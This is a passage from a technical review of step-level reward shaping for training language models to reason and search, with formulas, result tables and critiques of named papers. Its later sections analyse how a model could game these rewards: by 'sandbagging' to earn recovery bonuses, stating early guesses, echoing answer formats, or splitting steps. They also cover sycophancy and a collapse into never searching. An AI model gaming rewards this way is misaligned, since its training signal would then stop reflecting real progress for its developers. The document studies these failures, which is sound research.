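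They trained the scorer on 16 continuations per prefix and used it to choose among 16 finished solutions to problems with images. Averaged over four benchmarks, it chose correctly 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than an ordinary scorer, depending on the underlying model. In a second experiment, they stopped sampling once one solution was reliably ahead, which saved up to a third of the tokens and slightly raised accuracy.

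Li and colleagues did not use the scorer to train a model that solves problems. A trainer could use κ to shrink the reward for a change between two uncertain scores, but the rewards would no longer telescope if the factor differed at each step.

### SHAPE: cheap potentials and a tax on length

Sampling full continuations takes a lot of compute when solutions run to thousands of tokens. Ai and colleagues' method, SHAPE, instead interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, as Qu and colleagues did. The potential Φ is the share of eight such answers that are correct, each limited to about 16 tokens. SHAPE divides a solution into eight segments, or 16 for the largest model tested. It cuts where the model was most uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the reasoning could branch there.

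Sampling eight answers at each of eight boundaries adds at most about 1,000 tokens to a solution. In Ai and colleagues' measurements, training with eight segments took 1.17 times the resources of training with one. The estimates are still as noisy as any others based on eight samples, and they measure the chance of answering correctly at once rather than the success probability. In the counting problem, the plan makes eventual success much more likely, but it may hardly help a model that has to answer immediately. Forced answers therefore give most credit to the steps that make an immediate correct answer possible.

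As described earlier, SHAPE weights each segment by the outcome plus 0.3 times γ<sub>k</sub>Φ(s<sub>k+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>k</sub>). The discount depends on the segment's length L<sub>k</sub> relative to a reference length chosen in advance:

$$\gamma_k=\max\Big(0.9,\;1-0.1\,\frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

We can split the shaping term into the gain in potential and a tax:

$$\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)=\big[\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big]-(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_{k+1})$$

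The tax rises with the segment's length and the potential at its end, so the same gain is worth more early on. In a segment at or above the reference length, a rise from 0 to 0.25 earns 0.225, while a rise from 0.625 to 0.875 earns 0.1625.

SHAPE departs from an exact potential difference to encourage short solutions and early breakthroughs. Ai and colleagues' guarantee that correct solutions earn more than incorrect ones holds for any shaping weight below 0.5. With a shaping weight of 0.3, every segment of a correct solution has a weight of at least 0.7, and every segment of an incorrect one has a weight of at most 0.3.

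The discount must not fall too low either. If the potential is based on eight answers, a discount below 0.875 gives a negative reward for an improvement from 7/8 to 1. Ai and colleagues say this made collapse inevitable when they set the minimum discount to 0.7. But they report no collapse with a minimum of 0.8, which is also below 0.875.

To support the extra credit for early gains, they examined about 410,000 changes in potential during training. Each unit of gain went with a 0.65 increase in final success when it started from a potential of at most 0.25, 18% more than the 0.55 increase when it started from at least 0.5. This evidence is weak because noise could account for some of the difference. With exact success probabilities, both increases would be 1. Noise lowers the measured values, and it is greater at a potential of 0.5 than near 0.

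Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with outcome training by GRPO and with Qu and colleagues' method. The table averages five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO: accuracy (%), tokens | Qu and colleagues' method | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1, 6,111 | 51.9, 4,632 | 54.7, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6, 5,416 | 57.1, 4,238 | 59.4, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4, 9,650 | 74.2, 8,295 | 77.5, 7,404 |

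SHAPE was more accurate than both on every benchmark and used fewer tokens. It also beat GRPO on science questions and programming, although its training problems were all mathematical. The size of the average gain is less certain, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the one with 500.

It is also unclear how much of the shortening comes from the tax on length. When the discount was fixed at 0.9, so that the reward no longer depended on segment length, the smallest model used 13% more tokens than with full SHAPE on one of the 30-problem contests and 22% more on the other, but more than half of the reduction relative to GRPO remained. Ai and colleagues also credit the tax with ending hopeless attempts that would otherwise run to the token limit. Those attempts did largely disappear, but the formula does not explain why, because the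 tax is zero when the potential stays at zero, however long the segment.

Their criticism of Qu and colleagues' method has a similar problem. As they describe it, that method weights a segment by R + α(R − Φ(s<sub>k</sub>)), where R is the outcome. They argue that a model could deliberately lower its potential to earn a larger bonus for recovering, which they call *sandbagging*. But Φ(s<sub>k</sub>) is a baseline, and the bonus goes to the segment that recovers, not to the earlier one that lowered the potential. On average, the update points in the same direction as outcome training. In their experiment, the potential did fall more often late in training under the older method, but this could be because that method, unlike SHAPE, does not penalise a drop directly.

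### Step Potential: confidence and correctness

Reasoning models often keep checking after they have found the answer, and sometimes they talk themselves out of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, set out to reduce both habits. After each step they insert the opening of a final answer and have the model complete it five times, in at most ten tokens. They then compute two numbers from the model's probabilities:

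$$\mathrm{Conf}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\bar H_n\big),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y^*|}\pi\big(y^*_m\mid h,\,y^*_{<m}\big)$$

Confidence (Conf) is computed from H̄<sub>n</sub>, the average entropy of the tokens in the nth tentative answer. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one next token, so confidence is close to 1. Correctness (Acc) is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of the known answer y*, given h, the text so far plus the inserted opening. Other methods use the likelihood of the known answer on its own as a signal.

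Estimates based on probabilities vary much less than estimates based on counting successes. When Wu and colleagues repeated the probe at the same step, the variance of either number was at most about 0.004, compared with 0.25 for a single right-or-wrong continuation at p = 0.5. However, correctness is only a proxy for the chance of being right. If the answer 47 takes two tokens and the model gives the 4 a probability of 1 but the 7 a probability of 0.1, correctness is their average, 0.55, while the chance of writing 47 is only 0.1.

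The two numbers combine into the *Step Potential*:

$$\Phi=1.5\,\mathrm{Acc}\cdot\mathrm{Conf}+0.5\,\mathrm{Acc}-\mathrm{Conf}$$

A model that is confident and right has a potential of 1, one that is confident and wrong has −1, and an uncertain one is near 0. Greater confidence raises the potential when correctness is above two thirds and lowers it below that, so the reward discourages the model from settling on an answer too soon.

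Wu and colleagues treat a problem as solved once the potential exceeds 0.9 and count every later step as checking. To test this threshold, they had a much larger model mark the step where each correct solution first established its answer. In 86% of cases, this was exactly the step where the potential first passed 0.9. When they stopped the reasoning at that point, accuracy on two contests rose from 46.0% to 48.4%. They used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the result shows what a model could gain from perfect timing, not what it could do unaided.

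For training, they weight each token in step k by

$$A_k=A^{\text{group}}\Big[1-\alpha\big(1-e^{-C_k}\big)\Big]+\xi\,g(\Delta\Phi_k),$$

with α and ξ both 0.5. A<sup>group</sup> is the solution's outcome minus its group's average, and C<sub>k</sub> is the number of earlier steps with a potential above 0.9. The bracket reduces the credit for checking. Wu and colleagues say that it falls slowly at first to allow a brief check, but the formula does the opposite. The first checking step already keeps only 68% of the outcome credit, the second keeps 57%, and later ones approach 50%.

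The bracket also applies to wrong solutions, where the outcome term is a penalty. If the model finds the right answer and later abandons it, the step where this happens receives a smaller outcome penalty than the good steps before it. The second term has to correct this by penalising the fall in potential.

That second term is based on the change in potential, but it is far from an exact potential difference. Wu and colleagues rescale all the changes in a training batch to run from 0 to 1, take the exponential, and subtract the batch average. The exponential emphasizes large gains, but it also stops rises and falls from cancelling. Suppose the largest fall and the largest rise in a batch are equal in size, and most steps change nothing. The largest rise then earns about +1.07 and the largest fall about −0.65, before the factor of 0.5. A mistake followed by a full recovery therefore totals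 +0.42, while two steps that change nothing total zero. The mistake is still discouraged, because each step is weighted only by its own change.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with DAPO and Reinforce++-Baseline, two methods related to GRPO that reward only the outcome. Compared with DAPO, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 1.1 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.1 higher for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.8 higher for Qwen3-4B. Responses were 17%, 18% and 6% shorter, respectively. The reductions in length are therefore more convincing than the gains in accuracy.

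They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.86 | 6,825 |
| Without confidence in the potential | 62.43 | 6,967 |
| Without the reward for changes in potential | 62.47 | 6,773 |
| Without the reduced credit for checking | 63.98 | 7,517 |
| Reinforce++-Baseline | 62.41 | 7,964 |

Reducing the credit for checking saved about 700 tokens and made no clear difference to accuracy. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from the reward for changes in potential, but it depended on that reward's weight, ξ. Accuracy was 62.40% at ξ = 0.1 and 62.94% at ξ = 1, little or no better than without the reward.

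The model's behavior changed as intended. On two contests, correct solutions contained 614 tokens of checking, compared with 1,787 under DAPO. The share of wrong solutions that had earlier passed the 0.9 threshold fell from 9.5% to 2.7%. Both measures rely on the probe that shaped the training reward. The shorter responses are better evidence because response length can be measured without the probe.

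The probes added only 449 tokens per response during training, while the responses themselves became 857 tokens shorter than under DAPO. But the probes require a known answer in a fixed format and reasoning that divides cleanly into steps, and Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

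## How is progress measured by the likelihood of a known answer?

A trainer who already has the correct answer can avoid sampling altogether. After each step, the trainer appends the known answer to the text so far and reads off the probability that a model gives to those words. Step Potential combined a probability of this kind with a measure of confidence. Many other methods use it alone, usually as a logarithm, and define the progress of a step as the change in the log-likelihood of the known answer a*:

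$$\Delta_t=\log p(a^*\mid s_{t+1})-\log p(a^*\mid s_t)$$

Most methods divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't produce larger rewards. Researchers usually call the result *information gain*, but Liang, Ma and colleagues note in *IG-Search* (2026) that it is strictly a log-likelihood ratio for one particular answer.

Scoring a few answer tokens takes far less compute than generating continuations and gives the same number every time, but that number is not the probability of success.

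### One wording, and no time to think

The formula scores one wording of the answer. If the reference is "47", a step that makes the model more likely to write "forty-seven" can lower the score. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, found a more serious version of this problem when they trained models to answer questions by searching the web. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, and the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The model found that Nathalie Sarraute had written a book of that name, which made her an equally good answer, and received −0.81. Wang and colleagues found many such questions in the training data and consider them the main reason their method sometimes did worse than training on the outcome alone.

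The likelihood also doesn't account for later reasoning, because the model must answer immediately. In another example, the model had to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. It first looked up Augusta Marie, a sensible first step towards identifying her mother, and received −0.39. The page gave Augusta Marie's own dates, which probably made the correct date less likely. Looking up her parents then earned 0.45, and looking up her mother earned 0.78.

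### Logarithms and probabilities

On the log scale, a step earns the same reward for doubling a tiny probability as for doubling a large one, so the steps that earn the most are not always the ones that raise the probability by the largest amount.

| Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Change in probability | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | +0.009 | +2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.400 | +0.59 |
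| 0.000001 | 0.001 | +0.001 | +6.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −0.499 | −6.21 |

A rise in likelihood from 0.001 to 0.01 leaves the model almost certain to fail, yet it receives nearly four times the reward of a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The total reward also has no upper limit, because the gains in one solution can add up to minus the logarithm of the starting likelihood, and that likelihood can be arbitrarily close to zero.

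The argument for the log scale is that it gives a usable signal on hard questions. If every attempt fails, all get the same outcome reward, and the probability of the known answer barely changes. The log probability still separates an attempt that found relevant evidence from one that found none.

A less obvious drawback is that logarithms penalise risk. Suppose the likelihood is 0.20 and the model can run a search that raises it to 0.50 half the time and lowers it to 0.02 the other half. The search raises the average likelihood to 0.26, but the average log reward is (0.92 − 2.30)/2 = −0.69.

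Wang and colleagues directly compared log-likelihoods with probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 60.2 with log-likelihoods and 59.4 with probabilities. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.9 and 48.0. These differences are small, and the test favored log-likelihoods because the trainer rescaled the gains within each group of attempts at the same question. This rescaling removes most of the difference in the size of the gains between easy and hard questions.

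### TIPS: a teacher's likelihood as the potential

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use the log-likelihood as a potential for models that search while they reason. They divide an attempt into *turns*. In each turn the model reasons, sends a query and receives passages from Wikipedia. A second model, the *teacher*, then scores all the answers that the dataset accepts:

$$\Phi(S_k)=\log\sum_{m}p_{\text{teach}}\big(A^{(m)}\mid S_k\big),\qquad \Delta_k=\alpha\big[\Phi(S_k)-\Phi(S_{k-1})\big]$$

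S<sub>k</sub> is all the text up to the end of turn k, and the A<sup>(m)</sup> are the accepted answers. Summing their probabilities makes the measure less sensitive to wording when the dataset lists the alternatives. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model being trained, and the trainer replaces it with a newer copy every 200 updates. Xie and colleagues choose α so that the reward for a typical turn is about +0.2 or −0.2, compared with 1 for a correct final answer.

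Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct was trained with PPO on questions from two datasets and tested on seven. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

| Benchmark | PPO, outcome only | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.95 | 43.38 |
| TriviaQA | 63.71 | 64.31 |
| PopQA | 43.55 | 44.52 |
| HotpotQA | 34.46 | 42.95 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.94 | 42.96 |
| MuSiQue | 8.94 | 17.05 |
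| Bamboogle | 35.40 | 36.80 |
| Average | 37.28 | 41.71 |

Xie and colleagues summarise these results as improvements of 11.8% in exact match and 13.6% in F1. These are relative gains, equal to 4.4 and 6.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several pages. On the three benchmarks with simpler questions, it gained about one point.

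Some of TIPS's advantage comes from its stability. Ordinary PPO stopped improving after about 400 of the 500 updates and lost accuracy on several benchmarks during training, and GRPO collapsed after about 320 updates. TIPS had neither problem. It also beat PPO on four other models, with relative gains of 7% to 34%. Scoring the answers added about 12% to the computation and 16 to 18% to the time per update.

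### Does TIPS keep the conditions of the theorem?

Xie and colleagues claim that their reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is a difference in potential. Their method meets two of the conditions for this. The differences telescope because the trainer sums all later rewards without discounting, and the potential stays fixed within an attempt because the trainer updates the teacher only between batches.

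The final potential is the problem. Their proof assumes that it is zero, and they write that a developer can always ensure this by subtracting a constant from the potential. That is a mistake. The final potential differs from one attempt to the next, so no single constant makes it zero for all of them. Nor would subtracting a constant have any effect on training, because it cancels out of every difference. The pseudocode in their appendix pays the plain difference at every turn, including the last, and contains no reset. The return-to-go from turn k is then

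$$R+\alpha\big[\Phi(S_K)-\Phi(S_{k-1})\big].$$

The rewards for the turns in between cancel, leaving only Φ(S<sub>k−1</sub>) and Φ(S<sub>K</sub>). Φ(S<sub>k−1</sub>) is a harmless baseline, but Φ(S<sub>K</sub>) depends on what the model did, so it acts as a second outcome reward for ending the attempt in a state where the teacher assigns a high likelihood to the known answer.

This can change which attempt earns more. Xie and colleagues used values of α from 0.05 to 0.3. At 0.3, an attempt with a wrong answer can earn as much as one with a correct answer if its final likelihood is 28 times as high, for example 0.84 against 0.03. That could happen if the model found the right page but misread it in one attempt, and in the other worked out the correct answer from evidence that the teacher could not use. At 0.05, the likelihood would have to be about 500 million times as high, so a reversal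 is very unlikely.

Developers may leave out a proper reset because it would look strange. Log-likelihoods are negative, so setting the final potential to zero gives the model a positive reward at the end. With α = 0.2, an attempt that ends at a likelihood of 0.001 would receive 1.38, more than the reward for a correct answer. This final reward only cancels what the earlier turns gained or lost, so every attempt at the question gets the same total from shaping.

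The pseudocode also departs from the definition of the potential by averaging the log-likelihoods of the accepted answers instead of taking the logarithm of their summed probabilities. Suppose two accepted answers each have a likelihood of 0.10, and a search raises one to 0.80 but lowers the other to 0.01. The potential rises by 1.40 under the definition but falls by 0.11 under the average, which penalizes a very useful search.

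Xie and colleagues wrote this pseudocode to explain how much computation scoring takes, and their training code may differ. But one of their experiments also suggests that the shaping was not exact. With exact shaping, any teacher would give the same average update. When they used Llama3.1-8B as the teacher instead of a copy of the 7B model itself, exact match fell to 29.0%, far below ordinary PPO. A teacher from the Qwen family that they had already trained with TIPS reached only 30.0%. This is not proof, because a badly matched potential can also do harm by adding noise. They conclude that the teacher should behave like the model in training, whereas Setlur and colleagues got their best results with a prover that differed from it.

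Departing from the theorem may even have helped. Exact shaping should have little effect under PPO once the value network has learned to predict the potential. But a reward for ending with good evidence distinguishes between failed attempts, which are common on questions that need several facts.

### Other search agents

Wang and colleagues' method, IGPO, has the largest reported improvements of this kind, and they also compare its parts. They train with GRPO and use the model being trained as its own scorer. They rescale the likelihood gains and the outcome rewards separately, then weight each turn by the sum of the rewards from that turn on. The model could search Google and had up to ten turns. The table gives average F1 over the same seven benchmarks that TIPS used.

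| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Training on information gain alone worked slightly better than training on the outcome alone, and combining the two worked much better than either. The smaller model improved most, probably because its attempts at a question often all failed, which left no differences in reward for outcome-only GRPO to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information gain reward is not subject to hacking, since training on it alone did not collapse. The result shows that the reward tracks the task well in this setting, but it doesn't rule out hacking under longer training or in other tasks.

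Liang and colleagues' *IG-Search* did run into degenerate behaviour. They compare the likelihood of the answer given the documents a search returned with its average likelihood given random documents from other questions:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\log p(a^*\mid \text{real documents})-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(a^*\mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

Only the tokens of the search query receive this reward. When searches that did worse than random documents received the full penalty, the model could collapse into never searching, since not searching carried no penalty. Liang and colleagues now multiply negative values by 0.1. This solves that problem but leaves only a small penalty for bad searches. A search that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 is worth nothing on average, but it now earns an average reward of +0.45.

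They also divide the reward by the length of the query, because a reward for each token would favour needlessly long queries. They ignore gains and losses below 0.5, and compress values above 3, so that a gain of 10 counts as about 5.1. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B matched the reference answer 43.0% of the time on average, 1.6 points more than the best method that rewards whole attempts and 0.9 more than a rival method with step rewards. These gains are smaller than IGPO's, but the competing methods were stronger.

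*IG-Search* and IGPO take their likelihoods from the model being trained, whose probabilities shift as it learns. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model instead, so training cannot alter the scorer.

### Crediting only a new high

In mathematics, the main use of the signal has been to shorten solutions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning into pieces of about 350 tokens and compute the average log-likelihood per answer token, ℓ<sub>k</sub>, after each piece. A step earns a reward only if it takes the likelihood above every earlier value:

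$$\Delta_k=\max\Big(0,\;\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

Under this *running-maximum rule*, a model cannot earn anything by lowering the likelihood and then restoring it.

Solutions longer than the median correct solution to the same problem also receive a penalty P, equal to the fraction by which they exceed that length. Li and colleagues divide P among the steps, with most of it going to the steps that helped least:

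$$r_k=\Delta_k-P\,w_k,\qquad w_k\propto\exp\big(-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau\big)$$

The shares w<sub>k</sub> add up to 1, and τ controls how unequal they are. The table applies this to the counting problem, with τ = 1 and the success probabilities as likelihoods. The solution is 50% over the median, so P = 0.5.

| Step | Change in log-likelihood | Running-maximum reward | Share of penalty | Step reward |
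|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes the plan | +0.92 | 0.92 | 9% | +0.87 |
| 2. Restates the range | 0 | 0 | 23% | −0.12 |
| 3. Miscounts | −0.51 | 0 | 39% | −0.19 |
| 4. Corrects the count | +1.10 | 0.59 | 8% | +0.55 |
| 5. Answers 47 | +0.11 | 0.11 | 21% | 0.00 |

The running-maximum rule itself deducts nothing for the miscount, but the miscount receives the largest share of the penalty. The rule rewards the correction only for the part of its gain above the earlier maximum.

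For training, Li and colleagues subtract the average step reward among correct solutions, rescale, and then, for each step, sum the results from that step to the end. They give this sum a weight of 0.3 alongside the outcome and apply it only to correct solutions. Because they add up later rewards, most of the distinction between steps cancels, as it does in TIPS. Subtracting the average also penalizes length when the average step reward is positive, because each idle step then adds a negative amount to the sum. This may partly explain why solutions became shorter even when they switched off the explicit length penalty.

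The table shows average accuracy and length over six benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Outcome, with a penalty on the whole solution | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Step rewards only | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly | 46.3 | 5,499 |
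| The same, with the penalty spread by progress | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Distributing the penalty according to progress, rather than evenly, cut token use by a fifth and made no clear difference to accuracy. Training with step rewards but no outcome reward left the model worse than it was before training. On Qwen3-14B, the full method was only 0.2 points more accurate than GRPO but used 38% fewer tokens, so its main advantage is shorter responses.

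Li and colleagues also tested whether their score identifies the steps that matter. They deleted single steps from correct solutions and had the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one. In a second test, they sampled 16 continuations before and after a step. Where the model had succeeded less than 25% of the time, high-scoring steps raised success by 29 points and low-scoring ones by 14. The score therefore tracks progress, but on hard problems it leaves out a good deal of it, because some steps help set up a solution without yet making the answer more likely.

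Xie and colleagues tried the running-maximum rule in TIPS, where it lowered exact match to 35.2%, below ordinary PPO. They suspect that the rule discards useful information about harmful turns. It also lets a failed attempt keep its reward for evidence that the model found and then ignored. Li and colleagues prevent this by rewarding only correct solutions. Contrary to Xie and colleagues' argument, this version of TIPS does not preserve the optimal policy, because the highest likelihood an attempt reaches depends on the model's choices.

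### Certainty about a wrong answer

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) used an information-gain reward to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. Their models either withdrew correct answers when a user objected or accepted a false claim in the question. They first ran a tree search that tried many lines of reasoning and scored each step, then trained the model on the results with rewards for both progress and the outcome. They report that truthfulness improved by 31.9% to 46.4%, depending on the model and the type of sycophancy. These figures measure the combined effect of the search, the rewards and the training.

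Their reward for a step is the fall in the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

$$r_t=H_{t-1}-H_t$$

H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy that remains after the model has read the conversation and reasoned up to step t. Beigi and colleagues want to reward growing certainty about the truth. But if H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of the model's own distribution over answers, as they describe it, the formula rewards certainty in a wrong answer as much as certainty in the right one. Suppose a model gives 50% probability each to the right answer and the user's wrong one. Moving to 99% certainty in either gives a reward of +0.64. Using the log-likelihood of the known answer instead would give +0.68 for moving to the right answer and −3.91 for moving to the wrong one. With the entropy formula, only the outcome reward discourages the model from reasoning toward the user's wrong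 answer.

This is a practical concern because models become more certain of wrong answers as they reason. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B assigned to its eventual answer on mathematical questions with images. That probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Early guesses, familiar formats and split insights

A model might raise the likelihood by **stating a guess early**. Language models tend to repeat what is already in the text, so writing "the answer is probably 47" makes 47 more likely as the final answer even if no reasoning supports it. Suppose the known answer has a likelihood of 0.10, and a guess raises it to 0.90 if right and lowers it to 0.01 if wrong. If the model guesses right 10% of the time, the average reward is −1.85 on the log scale and about zero on the probability scale, so blind guessing gains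 nothing. Under the running-maximum rule, wrong guesses are not penalized, and the average rises to +0.22 on the log scale. Restricting the reward to correct solutions, as Li and colleagues do, removes most of this incentive. On the log scale, listing several candidates works better than guessing one. If naming five possible answers raises the likelihood of the right one from 0.01 to 0.20, the reward is 3.0.

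This loophole is only a possibility so far, because the experiments with TIPS, IGPO and Stepwise Penalization report no such behaviour. Wang and colleagues removed the final answers from correct attempts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the reasoning. It succeeded for 92.0% of the 7B model's attempts after IGPO and 89.0% after GRPO. This test doesn't rule out the loophole, because reasoning that states the answer early would also do well on it.

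**Echoing the answer's format** could work because the likelihood depends partly on form. If the reference is "22 November 1610" and the model would normally write the month first, mentioning any date with the day first makes the reference more likely. Raising the probability of the right form from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-likelihood, before any division by length, even though the model has learned nothing about the date. Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by wrapping the known answer in the same format that the model must use for its own. Liang and colleagues used random documents for comparison, rather than an empty context, because the length and layout of the text also affect the likelihood. The empty context gave the worst results in their tests. These studies provide some evidence that the signal responds to form, but none reports a model exploiting this.

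**Spreading one insight over several steps** gains nothing under the plain formula. The differences telescope, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is worth 2.20 whether it takes one step or four. Some modifications do reward splitting. One version of *PACR* (2025) rewards the share of steps that raise the likelihood at all, so a model could raise its score from 0.25 to 1 by turning one useful step out of four into four slightly useful ones. *IG-Search* compresses large gains, so a single gain of 6 counts as 4.4 while two gains of 3 count as 6 in total. Rahman and colleagues saw models split their steps when the reward was the share of correct steps, but with likelihood rewards this is still only a possibility. Li and colleagues make splitting harder by dividing the text into steps of a fixed number of tokens, so the model cannot choose how many steps a passage contains.

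## Can progress be read from the trained model's own probabilities?

A third way to measure progress compares two versions of a language model, usually one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Training raises the probability of steps that tend to earn reward, so a step is probably good if the later version gives it a much higher probability than the earlier one did. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the *log-ratio*, and researchers call a step reward based on it an *implicit process reward*. Computing this reward requires only one pass of the text through each model, without sampled continuations or a known answer.

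### Why a log-ratio can measure progress

Many training methods penalise a model for drifting from a fixed earlier copy, the *reference model*. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let Q\*(s,a) be the highest total the model can expect after taking step a at prefix s, counting later penalties. The best policy at that prefix is

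$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting this policy back into the objective shows that β log Z(s) is the value of the prefix, V\*(s). Taking logarithms then gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the step. *From r to Q* (2024) worked out this relationship for the individual tokens of a language model.

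With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, we can say more. The value of a prefix then depends only on p, the *reference model's* success probability from there:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

If β is small, the best policy writes almost exactly what the reference model would write if we kept only its correct solutions. Suppose the success probabilities in the counting problem belong to the reference model and β is 0.1. The trained model is 2.5 times as likely as the reference model to write the plan, because the plan raises the probability of success from 0.20 to 0.50. It is equally likely to restate the range, 0.6 times as likely to miscount and 3 times as likely to correct the count. The log-ratio for each step is therefore almost exactly the change in the logarithm of the success probability. This is a measure of progress under a prover, as in *Rewarding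 Progress*, with the reference model as the prover.

All of this assumes that the trained policy is optimal for its reward, which real training never quite achieves. If the policy isn't optimal, the log-ratio only reflects what training changed, including tone and formatting. *From r to Q* also shows that every language model is optimal for *some* reward, so the formula always gives an advantage, but it may be for an unintended reward. For example, if training mainly taught a model to number its steps, its log-ratio would measure progress towards numbered steps.

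### PRIME: a reward model that learns alongside the policy

PRIME, a method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, does not rely on that assumption. It uses a separate language model, π<sub>φ</sub>, as the reward model and trains it only on whether whole solutions are correct. The score of a solution is

$$C=\beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

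with β = 0.05, and training pushes C up for correct solutions and down for incorrect ones. Each term of the sum then serves as the reward for one token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had introduced this kind of reward model and used it to choose among finished solutions. PRIME uses it in reinforcement learning.

The policy, the reward model and the reference all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. In each round, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them. The trainer discards problems that were too easy or too hard, scores the remaining solutions with the reward model, and updates the reward model on their outcomes. It then updates the policy using both the token rewards and the outcomes. Because the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest solutions, it should be harder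 for the policy to drift toward solutions that the reward model scores wrongly.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 36.9% after 240 updates with the outcome reward alone, and to 41.0% after 240 updates with PRIME. A longer PRIME run of 592 updates reached 43.9%. Each PRIME update took 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time. Adding PRIME to three other training algorithms also improved their results by 1.7 to 3.6 points. In a small comparison with VinePPO, which samples continuations from every step, PRIME reached 18.8% in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4%.

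### Where PRIME's gain comes from

These gains look like evidence for step-level credit, but the algebra suggests otherwise. PRIME adds up the token rewards from the present token to the end of the solution. Let Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) be the sum of the token rewards before token t. Leaving aside the averages that PRIME subtracts, the weight for that token is

$$R+\sum_{k\ge t} r_k=R+C-\Phi(s_t).$$

Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) is a baseline, and the rest of each token's return is the true outcome R plus C, the reward model's score for the whole solution. Both R and C are the same for every token. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of the solution. In PRIME it is C, so the guarantee does not apply, although Cui and colleagues describe the method as potential-based shaping.

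One experiment by Cui and colleagues isolates the effect of C. Average test accuracy was 36.0% with the outcome reward alone, 36.6% with the reward model used only as a baseline (weight R − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>)), and 37.8% with it used as a source of rewards (weight R + C − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>)). They conclude that process rewards work better than value estimates. Since the last two weights differ only by C, a better description is that a second, learned outcome reward helped.

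It is not obvious why C should help when a program already checks the answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that an outcome model's score made no difference. C may be more useful because it is a graded score that can distinguish between two correct solutions or two incorrect ones, and because the reward model stays up to date.

### Updated and frozen reward models

To test the value of updating, Cui and colleagues trained another reward model in advance on about 500,000 extra solutions by Llama and Qwen models, then compared a frozen copy with one they kept updating. The frozen copy was highly accurate at first in distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. The updated copy became more accurate during training, and the policy trained with it did better on the test problems. The best results came from the reward model without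 advance training, which learned only from the policy's own solutions.
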